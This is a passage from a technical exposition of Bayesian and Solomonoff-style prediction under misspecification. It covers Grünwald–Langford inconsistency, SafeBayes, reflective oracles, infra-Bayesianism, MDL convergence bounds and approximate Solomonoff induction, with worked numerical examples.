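Even when the true environment is outside the class, the total log-loss of the mixture ξ exceeds that of any member ν by at most ln(1/w_ν), because the inequality ξ ≥ w_ν ν holds regardless of the true environment. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that other kinds of error need not stay close to those of the best member.

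In their example, the learner has to predict a label, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, from an endless list of binary features. Each candidate classifier copies one feature. To apply Bayes' rule, they turn each classifier into a probability model in which the classifier is wrong with the same unknown probability on every example. One good feature is wrong 20 per cent of the time. All the other features equal the label on 30 per cent of examples, and on the remaining 70 per cent each is an independent fair coin toss, so each is wrong 35 per cent of the time overall.

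After 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of which were coin tosses for the bad features, a particular bad feature has a 2^(−7000) chance of having matched every label. But the list is endless, so a feature with a perfect record probably occurs among the first 2^7000 or so. The theorem assumes a prior that falls only slightly faster than 1/k along the list, so this feature has a prior weight of roughly 2^(−7000). The good feature has made some 2,000 errors, and even with its error rate set to the best value, its model gives the labels a probability of about 2^(−7219). The bad feature therefore has the higher posterior weight, by a factor of around 2^219 if we ignore smaller terms. It will probably mislabel an example soon, but by then another feature further down the list will have a perfect record.

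A learner that picks the most probable classifier therefore keeps being wrong 35 per cent of the time. The full Bayesian average does no better if the bad features are wrong slightly more than half the time on the difficult examples, because the majority is then usually wrong on those examples. This construction produces a gap of at most about 16 percentage points. Giving the good classifier a larger prior weight doesn't help, as long as the weight is below one. Prior weights of the form 2^(−K(k)) also fall slowly enough for the argument to hold, so favouring short descriptions doesn't prevent the failure. If the class contained the true distribution, Solomonoff's bound would rule out this failure.

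The data do contain the information needed to find the good feature. Grünwald and Langford prove that a simple rule succeeds, which is to minimise a classifier's observed error rate plus the penalty

√( (ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m )

where P is the classifier's prior weight and m the number of examples. If the good feature has a prior weight of one half, it scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 after 10,000 examples. The lucky one scores 0 + 0.49.

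The Bayesian classifier's long-run error rate is at most H(μ), where μ is the best classifier's error rate and H(μ) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands on 1 with probability μ. If the best classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the limit is about 8 per cent. If it is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the limit is about 72 per cent, which is higher than the 50 per cent error rate of random guessing.

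This result is consistent with theorems like Berk's, which assume either that the class is simple enough for long-run averages to converge uniformly over its members, or that every mixture of members is also a member. The infinite list of features satisfies neither assumption. Adding all the mixtures to the class would restore convergence, but the mixture closest to the truth in KL divergence may classify worse than the best single feature.

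Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians seldom turn classifiers with outputs of 0 or 1 into probability models in this way. But in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found the same kind of failure in linear regression, a standard statistical method. They generated outcomes that depended on four predictors plus random noise, and let a Bayesian learner average over models with up to 50 or up to 100 predictors. The models assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere, but in the misspecified data half the points had no noise, with every predictor and the outcome exactly zero.

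Those points lie exactly on the correct line, so they look harmless. With correctly specified data, the learner did very well, whether it had 50 or 100 predictors to choose from. With the misspecified data, it gave most of its weight to models with too many predictors, predicted badly and was overconfident about its own accuracy. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed larger ones with 100 predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many predictors, but they have not proved it. They call their set-up "evilly chosen" and say that whether the problem occurs in real data still needs to be studied. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the learner may select arbitrarily bad models at fairly large sample sizes, even where it eventually settles on the best one.

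The log-loss of the Bayesian average stayed low throughout, and was even lower than that of the best single model. Grünwald and van Ommen identify this as the cause of the problem. Many over-complicated lines can agree where all predictors are zero and disagree everywhere else. Their averaged predictive distribution is then narrow at the noiseless points and wide at the others, which matches the real noise better than any single model in the class can. The posterior therefore gives these lines more weight, which makes the fitted line worse.

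### Giving the data less weight

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise each candidate's probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

w_ν(h_t) ∝ w_ν × ν(e_{1:t} | a_{1:t})^η

Raising the likelihood to the power η gives Bayes' rule when η = 1 and no learning when η = 0. In the classification example, the lucky feature fits the data 7,219 bits better than the good feature, but its prior is 7,000 bits worse. Setting η to 0.9 reduces the advantage in fit to 6,497 bits, so the good feature ends up with the higher posterior probability.

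The right value of η depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. The obvious Bayesian method is to choose the η whose averaged predictions have the lowest total log-loss. This tends to pick a value near 1, because that log-loss is the one measure on which the faulty average does well. Their method, SafeBayes, replaces the loss of the average by the average of the losses:

Σ_t E_ν[ −ln ν(e_t | h_{t−1} a_t) ]

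where ν is drawn from the posterior before step t. This is the expected loss of someone who predicts with a single randomly drawn model each time, and it is high when the posterior is spread over models that disagree. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes tried 25 values of η between 1 and 1/256. It did almost as well as ordinary Bayesian averaging when the models were correct and far better when they were not. The theorem behind it is narrower than the experiments. It requires that the ratio between any two models' probabilities for an observation stay below a fixed limit, and it applies to an average of all the posteriors so far.

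A lower learning rate also slows learning when the class contains the true environment. With η = ½, the true environment needs about twice as many steps to overtake a rival. No learning rate helps the learner with nine coins predict 0, 1, 0, 1, since it can at most find the best coin.

Jewson describes a more radical alternative, which replaces the log-loss in Bayes' rule with another measure of error, such as the number of wrong guesses. The learner can then minimize the error that matters for its task, and a single outlier has less influence. But these measures have no natural scale, so someone has to choose one. Counting each wrong guess as two instead of one leaves the best candidate unchanged but makes the posterior much more concentrated.

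### When the closest model depends on the policy

In all these examples, the learner's beliefs do not affect the data. For an agent whose beliefs influence what it sees, there may be no single closest model, because a model can be accurate about the results of one action and wrong about those of another.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Its class contains only two candidate environments, C and D.

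| Probability of a reward | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Candidate C | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Candidate D | 0.4 | 0.7 |

An agent that believes C presses left. It gets a reward half the time, which fits D better than C, so each press shifts the log odds towards D by 0.20 on average. Once the weight of C falls below 0.375, the agent expects more reward from the right button. Pressing right yields a reward 40 per cent of the time, which fits C better, so each press shifts the log odds back by 0.17 on average. Each candidate therefore fits the data better only while the agent acts on the other. If the agent always presses the button that looks better, in the long run it presses left on about 46 per cent of steps and earns 0.446 per step, compared with 0.5 for always pressing left.

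With other numbers, the agent can settle on the worse action. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 for left and 0.9 for right. One candidate is correct about left but gives right only 0.2, and another is correct about right but gives left 0.7. If the agent starts out convinced of the first candidate, it presses left, finds its predictions confirmed, and keeps pressing left. If it started out convinced of the second, it would press right, find those predictions confirmed, and earn 0.9 per step instead of 0.5. Thompson sampling has no guarantee here either, since Leike's theorem requires the true environment to be in the class.

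### Sequences that are only partly computable

A class that contains every computable environment can still be misspecified, because the true environment may not be computable. Consider a sequence in which each bit appears twice in a row, such as 00 11 00 00 11. Solomonoff's bound applies if the odd-numbered bits come from a fair coin, because a program can describe the whole process. If those bits instead encode which programs halt, no program can generate the sequence and the bound does not apply, even though each even-numbered bit is still a copy of the one before it.

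In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that, in such cases, the probability that the exact learner gives to the wrong bit converges to zero at the positions that a computable pattern determines. The result holds for normalised predictions. Without normalisation, there are sequences of doubled bits on which the learner repeatedly gives a substantial probability to the output ending. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) point out in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that the original proof gives no rate of convergence and relies on a private communication, of which they found no public version.

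They supply the missing rates, which are much worse than Solomonoff's. For a pattern as simple as "every second bit is 0", no constant limits the total error for all sequences that follow it. The total can grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the sequence's length, but the sum of the squared errors stays bounded. Similarly, errors of 1/n at the nth position add up to about 14 over the first million positions and keep growing, while their squares never add up to more than 1.65.

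Even the bound on the squares may be very large. If a program of k bits can check the pattern, the bound grows roughly as 4^k, which is over a trillion for k = 20. By comparison, Solomonoff's bound for a computable sequence with a 20-bit program is about 14. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound that grows only as a power of k is possible for patterns in general.

They prove a bound for rules that sort inputs into two classes, provided that the rule runs within a fixed time limit. Their example is a learner that must classify film files as colour or black and white. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films is extremely complicated. Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of both together, whereas theirs depends only on the rule. For squared errors, their bound grows only slightly faster than k³.

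The total is unbounded because the learner also has to assign probabilities to the unpredictable part of the sequence. If it receives the films as inputs, as an environment receives actions, the total error on the labels is bounded by a constant for each rule. The conditional mixture used for AIXI already treats actions as inputs, but it still has to predict every percept, including the unpredictable ones.

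### Environments that contain other agents

AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally not in AIXI's class. Most Bayesian agents have the same problem, because learning over a class usually takes more computing power than any member of the class has. In game theory, a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who know the game, have such priors and choose optimally will eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing policy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses of Bayesian agents who learn over it.

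*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The class contains every policy that cooperates until a certain step, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on, together with the policy that never defects first. Whatever prior an agent has over these policies, its best response is also in the class. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property, since the best response may then lie outside the class.

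One solution for large classes uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself query the oracle. When the probability equals p, the definition allows any answer, including a random one. This avoids the contradiction that a diagonal argument would otherwise produce. Suppose a program uses the oracle to predict its own output bit and always prints the other bit. The oracle gives each answer with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the value of p in its query.

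Programs with access to a reflective oracle can compute a class of environments that contains its own mixture and the optimal policies for that mixture. A Bayesian agent with this class can therefore give positive weight to an environment containing other agents like itself. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit, so it is weaker than a halting oracle, and an ordinary program could in principle approximate these agents.

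Even with a grain of truth, agents can still fail to learn best responses if they don't know which game they are playing. In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give each player a dogmatic prior that keeps it to a fixed policy. The first player repeats "heads, heads, tails" and wins two thirds of the time, while the second always plays heads and wins one third of the time. Neither adapts to the other, though either could win every round by doing so. But if all players use Thompson sampling over the same class, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to one.

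These agents still treat themselves as separate from their environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the candidates are whole universes that include the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Unlike AIXI, it therefore treats its actions as evidence about the world. If two copies of such an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to obtain a grain of truth, for a class that includes all computable universes.

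An oracle does not help a physical agent with limited memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a finite pattern inside a computation such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with simple rules that can simulate any computer. They prove that the agent then faces a POMDP with infinitely many hidden states. Because the environment always has more capacity than the agent, they argue that the agent should keep adapting instead of looking for a final model.

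### Sets of environments as hypotheses

In infra-Bayesianism, which AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has developed with Alexander Appel since 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit copies the bit before it" is the set of all distributions with that property, computable or not. The doubled sequence belongs to this set even if no program can generate its odd bits, so the hypothesis is true even though it doesn't specify those bits.

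The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. Suppose it can bet on each bit at even odds or decline. On even bits, it bets that the previous bit will repeat and always wins. On odd bits, it declines because any bet would lose in the worst case. As in ordinary Bayesian learning, the agent can start with a prior over many such hypotheses. The aim is to guarantee that if one of them is true, the agent eventually does about as well as that hypothesis allows in the worst case. The hypotheses must still be learnable, and traps can prevent the agent from learning them.

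The less specific the hypothesis, the weaker the guarantee. The set of all environments certainly contains the true one, but its worst case is usually no reward at all. Planning for the worst case can also make an agent turn down favorable bets. Suppose the odd bits are fair coin tosses, and a bet on one of them wins 3 if it is 1 and loses 1 if it is 0. The bet gains 1 on average, but an agent whose only hypothesis is the doubling pattern declines it every time, because the odd bits might all be 0. The agent would accept if it had also learned that the odd bits are random, but it could learn this only if the class included that more specific hypothesis.

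Updating becomes more complicated too. If the agent applied Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and then looked for the new worst case, it might abandon a plan that was optimal at the start. To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel's update rule also tracks how much reward the agent could expect in the histories that did not occur, which an ordinary Bayesian agent can ignore.

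## Keeping only the best hypothesis

Even when the true environment is in the class, averaging over thousands or millions of candidates is expensive. The commonest shortcut is to search for the single candidate with the highest product of prior weight and probability of the data, and to ignore the others. Statisticians call this candidate the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. It is also the choice of two-part minimum description length (MDL), because maximising w_ν ν(x) is the same as minimising

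log₂(1/w_ν) + log₂(1/ν(x))

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the candidate, and the second is the number needed to describe the data using the candidate. Here x is the string of percepts so far, which is the whole history because the main results are about prediction without actions.

### Three ways to predict

Let Q(x) be the highest value of w_ν ν(x) in the class, and let ν^x be the candidate that reaches it. In 2004, Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, distinguished three ways of predicting the next percept e:

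- The static predictor finds ν^x and uses its prediction, ν^x(xe) / ν^x(x).
- The dynamic predictor searches again for each possible next percept and compares the scores, Q(xe) / Q(x).
- The hybrid predictor searches like the dynamic one but drops the prior weights, which gives ν^{xe}(xe) / ν^x(x).

The earlier example with candidate A (two hidden states, prior weight 1/4) and candidate B (a fair coin, prior weight 3/4) shows how the static and dynamic predictors differ. After the percepts 1, 1, 1, the coin scores 0.0938 and A scores 0.0761, so the static predictor uses the coin and gives the next 1 a probability of 0.5. If the next percept is a 1, A has the highest score, 0.0616. If it is a 0, the coin still has the highest score, 0.0469. The dynamic predictor divides each of these two scores by 0.0938, the coin's score before the next percept.

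| Predictor | Value for 1 | Value for 0 | Probability of 1 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.639 | 0.361 | 0.639 |
| Static | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.658 | 0.5 | 0.568 |
| Hybrid | 1.973 | 0.5 | 0.798 |

The dynamic values come from different candidates, so they add up to more than one and need rescaling. The hybrid value for a 1 cannot be a probability.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, describe static prediction as used everywhere in machine learning. Training a neural network with a complexity penalty, then predicting with that network alone, is approximately static MDL. The dynamic predictor is easier to analyse but rare in practice, because it takes almost as much computation as the full mixture.

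### The bound and where the proof loses a factor

For any countable class that contains the true environment μ, Poland and Hutter proved that the total squared error of the rescaled dynamic predictor satisfies

S_n ≤ 1/w_μ + ln(1/w_μ)

Solomonoff's bound for the mixture is the second term alone. The dynamic predictor's bound is still finite, so its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. But if μ has a prior weight of 2^(−20), the bound is about 14 for the mixture and about 1,048,590 for the dynamic predictor. The mixture's bound grows linearly with the complexity of μ, while the dynamic predictor's grows exponentially.

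The proof starts like Solomonoff's, by bounding the squared error by the KL divergence. With x standing for the percepts before step t, the divergence splits into two sums:

Σ_t E_μ[ ln( μ(e_t | x) Q(x) / Q(xe_t) ) ] + Σ_t E_μ[ ln( Σ_e Q(xe) / Q(x) ) ]

In the first sum, the factors Q cancel from one step to the next. Since Q(x) is at least w_μ μ(x), this sum is at most ln(1/w_μ), the same bound as for the mixture.

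The second sum is the price of rescaling. For the mixture it would add nothing, because the mixture's probabilities for the possible continuations add up to no more than its probability for the history. The top scores Q can add up to more. As ln u ≤ u − 1, the expected logarithm at one step is at most

Σ_x ( μ(x) / Q(x) ) × ( Σ_e Q(xe) − Q(x) )

where x runs over all histories of that length. The ratio μ(x)/Q(x) can be as large as 1/w_μ. If every candidate is a probability measure, the brackets are never negative, and over all steps and histories they add up to at most one, because Q never exceeds the mixture. (Semimeasures need an extra step.) The second sum is therefore at most 1/w_μ. The prior weight enters the first sum inside a logarithm and the second sum outside it, and that is where the exponential factor comes from.

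The static predictor has a limit of the same kind, which Poland and Hutter (2005) give as 21/w_μ in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*. They derive it by adding the dynamic predictor's distance from the truth to the static predictor's distance from the dynamic predictor. They also extend the result to learners that receive an input before each prediction.

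The static guarantee does not extend to log-loss. Suppose the true environment is a fair coin, and its only rival always outputs 0 and has 1/128 of the coin's weight. If the first eight bits are all 0, which has probability 1/256, the rival has the higher score. The static predictor then assigns probability zero to the next bit being 1, although the coin is equally likely to produce 1 or 0, so the expected log-loss is infinite. The squared error at that step is only 1/2.

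### Many rivals with the same score

Poland and Hutter give an example in which the exponential error occurs. It has N deterministic hypotheses, each with prior weight 1/N. The true hypothesis prints 1s forever. The kth of the N − 1 rivals prints 1s before step k and 0s from step k onward.

Before step t, the learner has seen t − 1 ones. These rule out the rivals that switch before step t, and every remaining hypothesis has a score of 1/N. The best hypothesis is the rival that switches at step t if the next percept is a 0, and any of the others if it is a 1, so the best score is 1/N either way. The rescaled dynamic predictor therefore gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. Its squared error is ½ at each of the first N − 1 steps, for a total of (N − 1)/2.

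With N = 1,024, the total is 511.5. The theorem's upper bound is 1,031, about twice the actual total.

The mixture does far better on the same data. At the first step it gives a 0 a probability of only 1/1,024, because one hypothesis predicts a 0 and 1,023 predict a 1. Before step t there are N − t + 1 hypotheses left, of which one predicts a 0, so the squared error is 2/(N − t + 1)². Adding this up gives

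2 × (1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/1,024²) ≈ 1.29

No single rival scores higher than the hypothesis that switches next, so comparing the best hypothesis that predicts a 0 with the best that predicts a 1 gives a tie at every step. The number of hypotheses that predict a 1 counts against predicting a 0, but a learner that keeps only the highest-scoring hypothesis ignores this number.

The static predictor's error depends on how it breaks the ties. It makes no errors if it picks the true hypothesis at the start. But if the weights differ very slightly, with rivals that switch earlier slightly more probable than those that switch later and the true hypothesis least probable, it always selects the rival that is about to switch. It then predicts 0 with certainty and is wrong 1,023 times in a row, for a total squared error of 2,046.

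Adding the mixture as a candidate, with half the total weight, would fix the problem in this example. After t − 1 ones, the mixture has N − t + 1 times the score of any other hypothesis, and the dynamic predictor then gives exactly the mixture's probabilities. The class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures contains its own mixture, so the top score in that class is always at least a constant fraction of the mixture's probability. But a learner that uses this candidate has to calculate the average that keeping only the best hypothesis was meant to avoid.

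The order of the data matters too. In the example, each step is a new situation on which the surviving hypotheses have not yet been tested. When data points are drawn independently from one distribution, a rule that fits the past ones will usually fit most future ones. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), if the true rule has k bits, a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data needs on the order of k/ε data points in this case to reach an error rate of ε. For a 10-bit rule and a 1% error rate, that is 1,000 data points, up to a constant factor.

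### Coins that are too close together

The deterministic rivals are an artificial class, but the exponential error can also occur in a simpler one. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) studies static prediction when every candidate is a coin with a fixed bias. In its example, the true coin is fair, and its 2^N − 1 rivals give a 1 with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. All 2^N coins have the same weight, 2^(−N). Poland and Hutter's result implies that S_n eventually exceeds (2^N − 5)/42. (Their own figure is half of this because they count each deviation once, while S_n counts it twice.) For N = 20, this is about 25,000, compared with a limit of 13.9 for the mixture.

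A coin at distance d from the fair coin stays competitive for about 1/d² tosses, and each time the learner selects it, the squared deviation is d². Each such coin therefore adds roughly the same amount to the total squared deviation, however small d is.

However, most of this error arrives extremely late. The hundredth rival differs from a fair coin by 2^(−101), and telling the two apart takes roughly 10^60 tosses. At step n, the expected squared error is at most proportional to K/n, where K is the true coin's description length in bits, so the total over the first n tosses is at most proportional to K ln n. The total can therefore be large even if the predictions are good at every point a real learner reaches. The deterministic example is worse because its errors begin at the first step and continue at the same rate.

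The exponential gap disappears when few coins with short descriptions have biases close to the true one. It is enough that describing any other coin whose bias is within 2^(−k) of the true bias takes a number of bits that grows in proportion to k. For example, if all the biases are finite binary fractions and a description takes at least one bit per binary digit, a coin that differs from a fair one by 2^(−1000) has a weight of at most 2^(−1000), and the total error is at most a constant times K. The constant in the proof is "quite huge", but in Poland and Hutter's simulations S_n stayed below about K. They advise users of MDL to choose the class and the prior carefully, though the mixture also works with unfavourable ones.

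Program length does not meet this condition. The number ½ + 2^(−1000) has a very short program, as do many other numbers extremely close to one half. Poland and Hutter conjecture a bound that would be only slightly larger than K for some coins, but have not proved it. They also show that one can rebuild any universal machine to give each of the million crowded coins a 20-bit code, which brings the large error back. It is not known whether a "natural" machine could have this property.

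The choice of machine therefore matters more for this shortcut than for the mixture. If describing μ takes ten more bits on a new machine, Solomonoff's bound rises by 6.9, while the general bound for the best single hypothesis is multiplied by about a thousand.

### When the winner keeps changing

The static and dynamic predictors converge even if the learner never settles on one hypothesis. The hybrid predictor may not converge in that case, because it compares the probabilities given by two different selected hypotheses without including their weights.

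In Poland and Hutter's counterexample, two environments output almost nothing but 1s. The probability of a 0 at successive steps is 1/4, 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 and so on in the first, and 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/32, 1/32 and so on in the second. On a run of 1s, the ratio of the second environment's probability to the first's goes 0.667, 0.778, 0.726, 0.750 and so on, alternating below and above its limit of about 0.742. If the prior weights exactly offset this limit, the selected environment changes at every step. The hybrid values for another 1 then alternate between about 0.74 and 1.35, although its true probability approaches one. Rescaling would correct the prediction here, since the value for a 0 is close to zero, but the selected environment would still keep changing.

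Poland and Hutter state a condition under which the best hypothesis eventually stops changing, with probability one. Every candidate must treat successive percepts as independent, and the true environment must never give a possible percept a probability below some fixed positive number. The hybrid predictor then converges, but the result gives no rate of convergence. The independence requirement excludes most environments with hidden states, because their percepts depend on one another.

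Hutter later proved a stronger kind of convergence for the static predictor in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009). With probability one, the selected model's probabilities for the entire future approach the true ones, as the mixture's do. The total error for predictions h steps ahead is at most 21h/w_μ, so the bound still grows exponentially with complexity.

### Searching imperfectly

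All these results assume that the learner finds the best hypothesis, which real training procedures rarely do. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, ask how far from the best the selected hypothesis may be. They score each candidate by

λ log₂(1/w_ν) + log₂(1/ν(x))

where λ sets how heavily complexity counts, and ordinary MDL has λ = 1.

Suppose first that the selected candidate's score is always within C bits of the lowest. If λ is at least 1, the total squared error is at most 336 λ 2^(C/λ) / w_μ. When C = 10, the factor 2^(C/λ) is 1,024 for λ = 1 but only 2 for λ = 10, although the factor λ is then ten times larger. Li and colleagues also construct cases in which the error comes within a constant factor of this limit.

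If λ is below 1, the guarantee fails, because a program that memorises the data can score better than the true hypothesis. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times and λ = 0.9. The fair-coin hypothesis takes very few bits to describe, and encoding the tosses under it takes another 1,000. A program that stores all the tosses is about 1,020 bits long, but multiplying by λ reduces this to about 918, so the program is chosen over the fair coin. It can predict anything for the next toss, and after that toss another such program can replace it.

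Penalising complexity more than usual also helps on individual sequences. Li and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Milovanov that, with exact search and λ above 2, the total error is finite on every sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness for the true environment. The Solomonoff mixture's predictions, by contrast, fail to converge on some of these sequences.

A slack that is a percentage of the score is never safe, whatever the value of λ, because the score grows with the length of the data and the permitted slack grows with it. Encoding the tosses of a fair coin takes one bit per toss under the true hypothesis. Under the hypothesis that the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.55, it takes 1.00725 bits per toss on average, so in a long sequence this hypothesis typically stays within one per cent of the best score. A learner with that tolerance may keep using it forever, with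 a squared error of 0.005 per toss. Training a model until its loss is within one per cent of the minimum likewise doesn't rule out a persistent error of this kind.

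## Predictors that are close to the mixture on average

A learner can also imitate the mixture's predictions without searching for hypotheses. Suppose we repeatedly draw an environment from the prior, use it to generate a sequence, and train a predictor ρ to lower its log-loss on these sequences. The sequences are then draws from the mixture ξ, so no predictor can have a lower expected log-loss than ξ, and ρ's expected log-loss exceeds ξ's by the KL divergence D(ξ‖ρ). In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks this way on data from universal Turing machines. In practice, training stops before the divergence reaches zero.

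In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a preprint posted in October 2026, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng study how much harm the remaining divergence does. For prediction without actions, they prove that the harm is tiny on average over the prior but can be enormous in a single environment. They state that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised. The main arguments are short and use standard techniques.

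### The guarantee for a single environment

Let η be an upper limit on D(ξ‖ρ), measured in bits, for sequences of any length. Let S_n(μ, ρ) be the cumulative squared error of ρ over n steps when μ is the true environment. For any countable class of probability measures that contains μ, Li and Teng prove that

S_n(μ, ρ) ≤ 1.10 × ( log₂(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ )

The first term is Solomonoff's bound, apart from a constant factor of about 1.58. The second term comes from the approximation and is inversely proportional to the prior weight. The table gives both bounds for a predictor within a millionth of a bit of the mixture.

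| Prior weight of μ | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | 23.1 |
| 2^(−30) | 20.8 | 1,210 |
| 2^(−40) | 27.7 | 1.2 million |

The second term is below one only if η is smaller than the prior weight w_μ. For an environment with a 100-bit program, that means a divergence below 2^(−100) bits. A learner that keeps only the best hypothesis has a worse guarantee, because the general bound of Li and colleagues is proportional to 1/w_μ even when the search is perfect. For a predictor close to the mixture, η multiplies 1/w_μ, so imitating the mixture more closely reduces the bound.

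### Why the bound holds

In environment μ, the divergence of ρ splits into two averages:

D_n(μ‖ρ) = E_μ[ log₂( μ(x)/ξ(x) ) ] + E_μ[ log₂( ξ(x)/ρ(x) ) ]

where x is the sequence of the first n percepts. Dominance limits the first average to log₂(1/w_μ). The second looks just as easy. No sequence is more than 1/w_μ times as probable under μ as under ξ, and the average of the same logarithm under ξ is at most η, which suggests a limit of η/w_μ. But the logarithm is negative wherever ρ gives a sequence more probability than ξ does. These negative terms can keep the average under ξ low without doing the same under μ.

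Li and Teng get round this by attaching labels to sequences. Draw x from ξ and label it "μ" with probability w_μ μ(x)/ξ(x), which is the posterior weight of μ. The label then appears with total probability w_μ, and the labelled sequences have exactly the distribution μ. Next, draw sequences from ρ and label them by the same rule. Call the total probability of the label r, and the distribution of the labelled sequences ρ₁. Because the rule is the same in both cases, the labels add nothing to the divergence between ξ and ρ, which splits into a part for the labels and a part for the sequences that carry them:

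D_n(ξ‖ρ) ≥ d(w_μ‖r) + w_μ D_n(μ‖ρ₁)

Here d(w_μ‖r) is the divergence between two coins that land on "μ" with probabilities w_μ and r. (The inequality leaves out a term for unlabelled sequences, which is never negative.)

So ρ₁ diverges from μ by at most η/w_μ. Replacing ρ₁ with ρ adds at most log₂(1/r) bits, since ρ(x) is at least r ρ₁(x). This addition could be too large if r were far below w_μ, but then d(w_μ‖r) would account for much of the divergence that η allows. Balancing the two effects gives the factor e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

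For squared error there is a shorter argument, because squares are never negative. Along the histories that μ produces, the total squared distance between the predictions of ξ and ρ is at most 1/w_μ times the same total under ξ, and hence at most (ln 2) η/w_μ. The distance from μ to ξ and the distance from ξ to ρ combine like two sides of a triangle, so

S_n(μ, ρ) ≤ (ln 2) × ( √log₂(1/w_μ) + √(η/w_μ) )²

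With a weight of 2^(−30) and η of one millionth, this gives 1,014 instead of 1,210. The labelling argument is still useful because it also bounds the log-loss.

### Spoiling the predictions after a rare prefix

A small class of environments shows how a predictor can come within a factor of two of this limit. The class has 2^30 environments, each with weight 2^(−30), and each prints its own 30-bit prefix and then zeros forever. The exact mixture gives each of the first 30 bits a probability of ½, so its squared error is ½ per step. After that, only one environment fits the observed bits, and the mixture predicts every zero with certainty. Its total error is therefore 15 in every environment.

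Now choose one prefix and let ρ copy the mixture everywhere else. After this prefix, ρ gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each for the next 1,073 steps, although the next bit is certain to be 0. Each spoiled prediction costs one bit of log-loss when it occurs, but it occurs with probability only 2^(−30). The divergence is therefore

1,073 × 2^(−30) ≈ 0.000000999 bits

which is just under a millionth. In the chosen environment, each of these predictions adds ½ to the squared error. That makes 536.5 in total, so the error rises from 15 to 551.5.

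Someone who uses ρ to guess the next bit could do worse than this. If the spoiled predictions gave the correct 0 a probability of 0.49, each would add slightly more than one bit of loss, and η would still allow 1,043 of them. They would then guess wrong 1,043 times in a row on a string of zeros.

The same construction works for any deterministic environment. If the mixture assigns probability q to a prefix of the sequence, a predictor can spoil ⌊η/q⌋ of the predictions after that prefix. This number is largest when hardly any other environment starts with the prefix, because q is then close to w_μ.

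For the Solomonoff prior, one has to prove that such prefixes exist. Li and Teng use the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute to any accuracy. A rough argument starts from the fact that the mixture must give at least one of the 2^n n-bit strings a probability of at most 2^(−n). An environment μ that prints this string followed by zeros has a complexity K(μ) of at most about n + log n bits, so the damage is η·2^(K(μ)) divided by some power of K(μ).

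Prefixes of a special form remove the division: m ones, a zero, and then any m bits. For m = 3 these are the eight strings from 1110000 to 1110111. The number of ones at the start determines where the string ends, so no string of this form is the beginning of another. The mixture's probabilities for all these strings, over all values of m, therefore add up to at most one. Because a program can also approximate these probabilities from below, the probability of a string y exceeds 2^(−K(y)) by at most a constant factor. For each m, at least one of the 2^m strings has a complexity of m bits or more. The environment that prints this string and then zeros is hardly more complex than the string, so q is within a constant factor of 2^(−K(μ)).

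For infinitely many environments μ, some predictor within η of the mixture has a total error of at least a constant times K(μ) + η·2^(K(μ)). The upper bound therefore can't be improved by more than a constant factor in general. However, the predictor with this error is different for each environment.

### The average over environments

No single predictor can do this kind of damage in many environments at once. With E_w for the average over environments drawn from the prior,

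E_w[ S_n(μ, ρ) ] = E_w[ S_n(μ, ξ) ] + S_n(ξ, ρ)

The last term is at most (ln 2) η, so it limits the average excess error to 0.69 millionths when η is one millionth of a bit.

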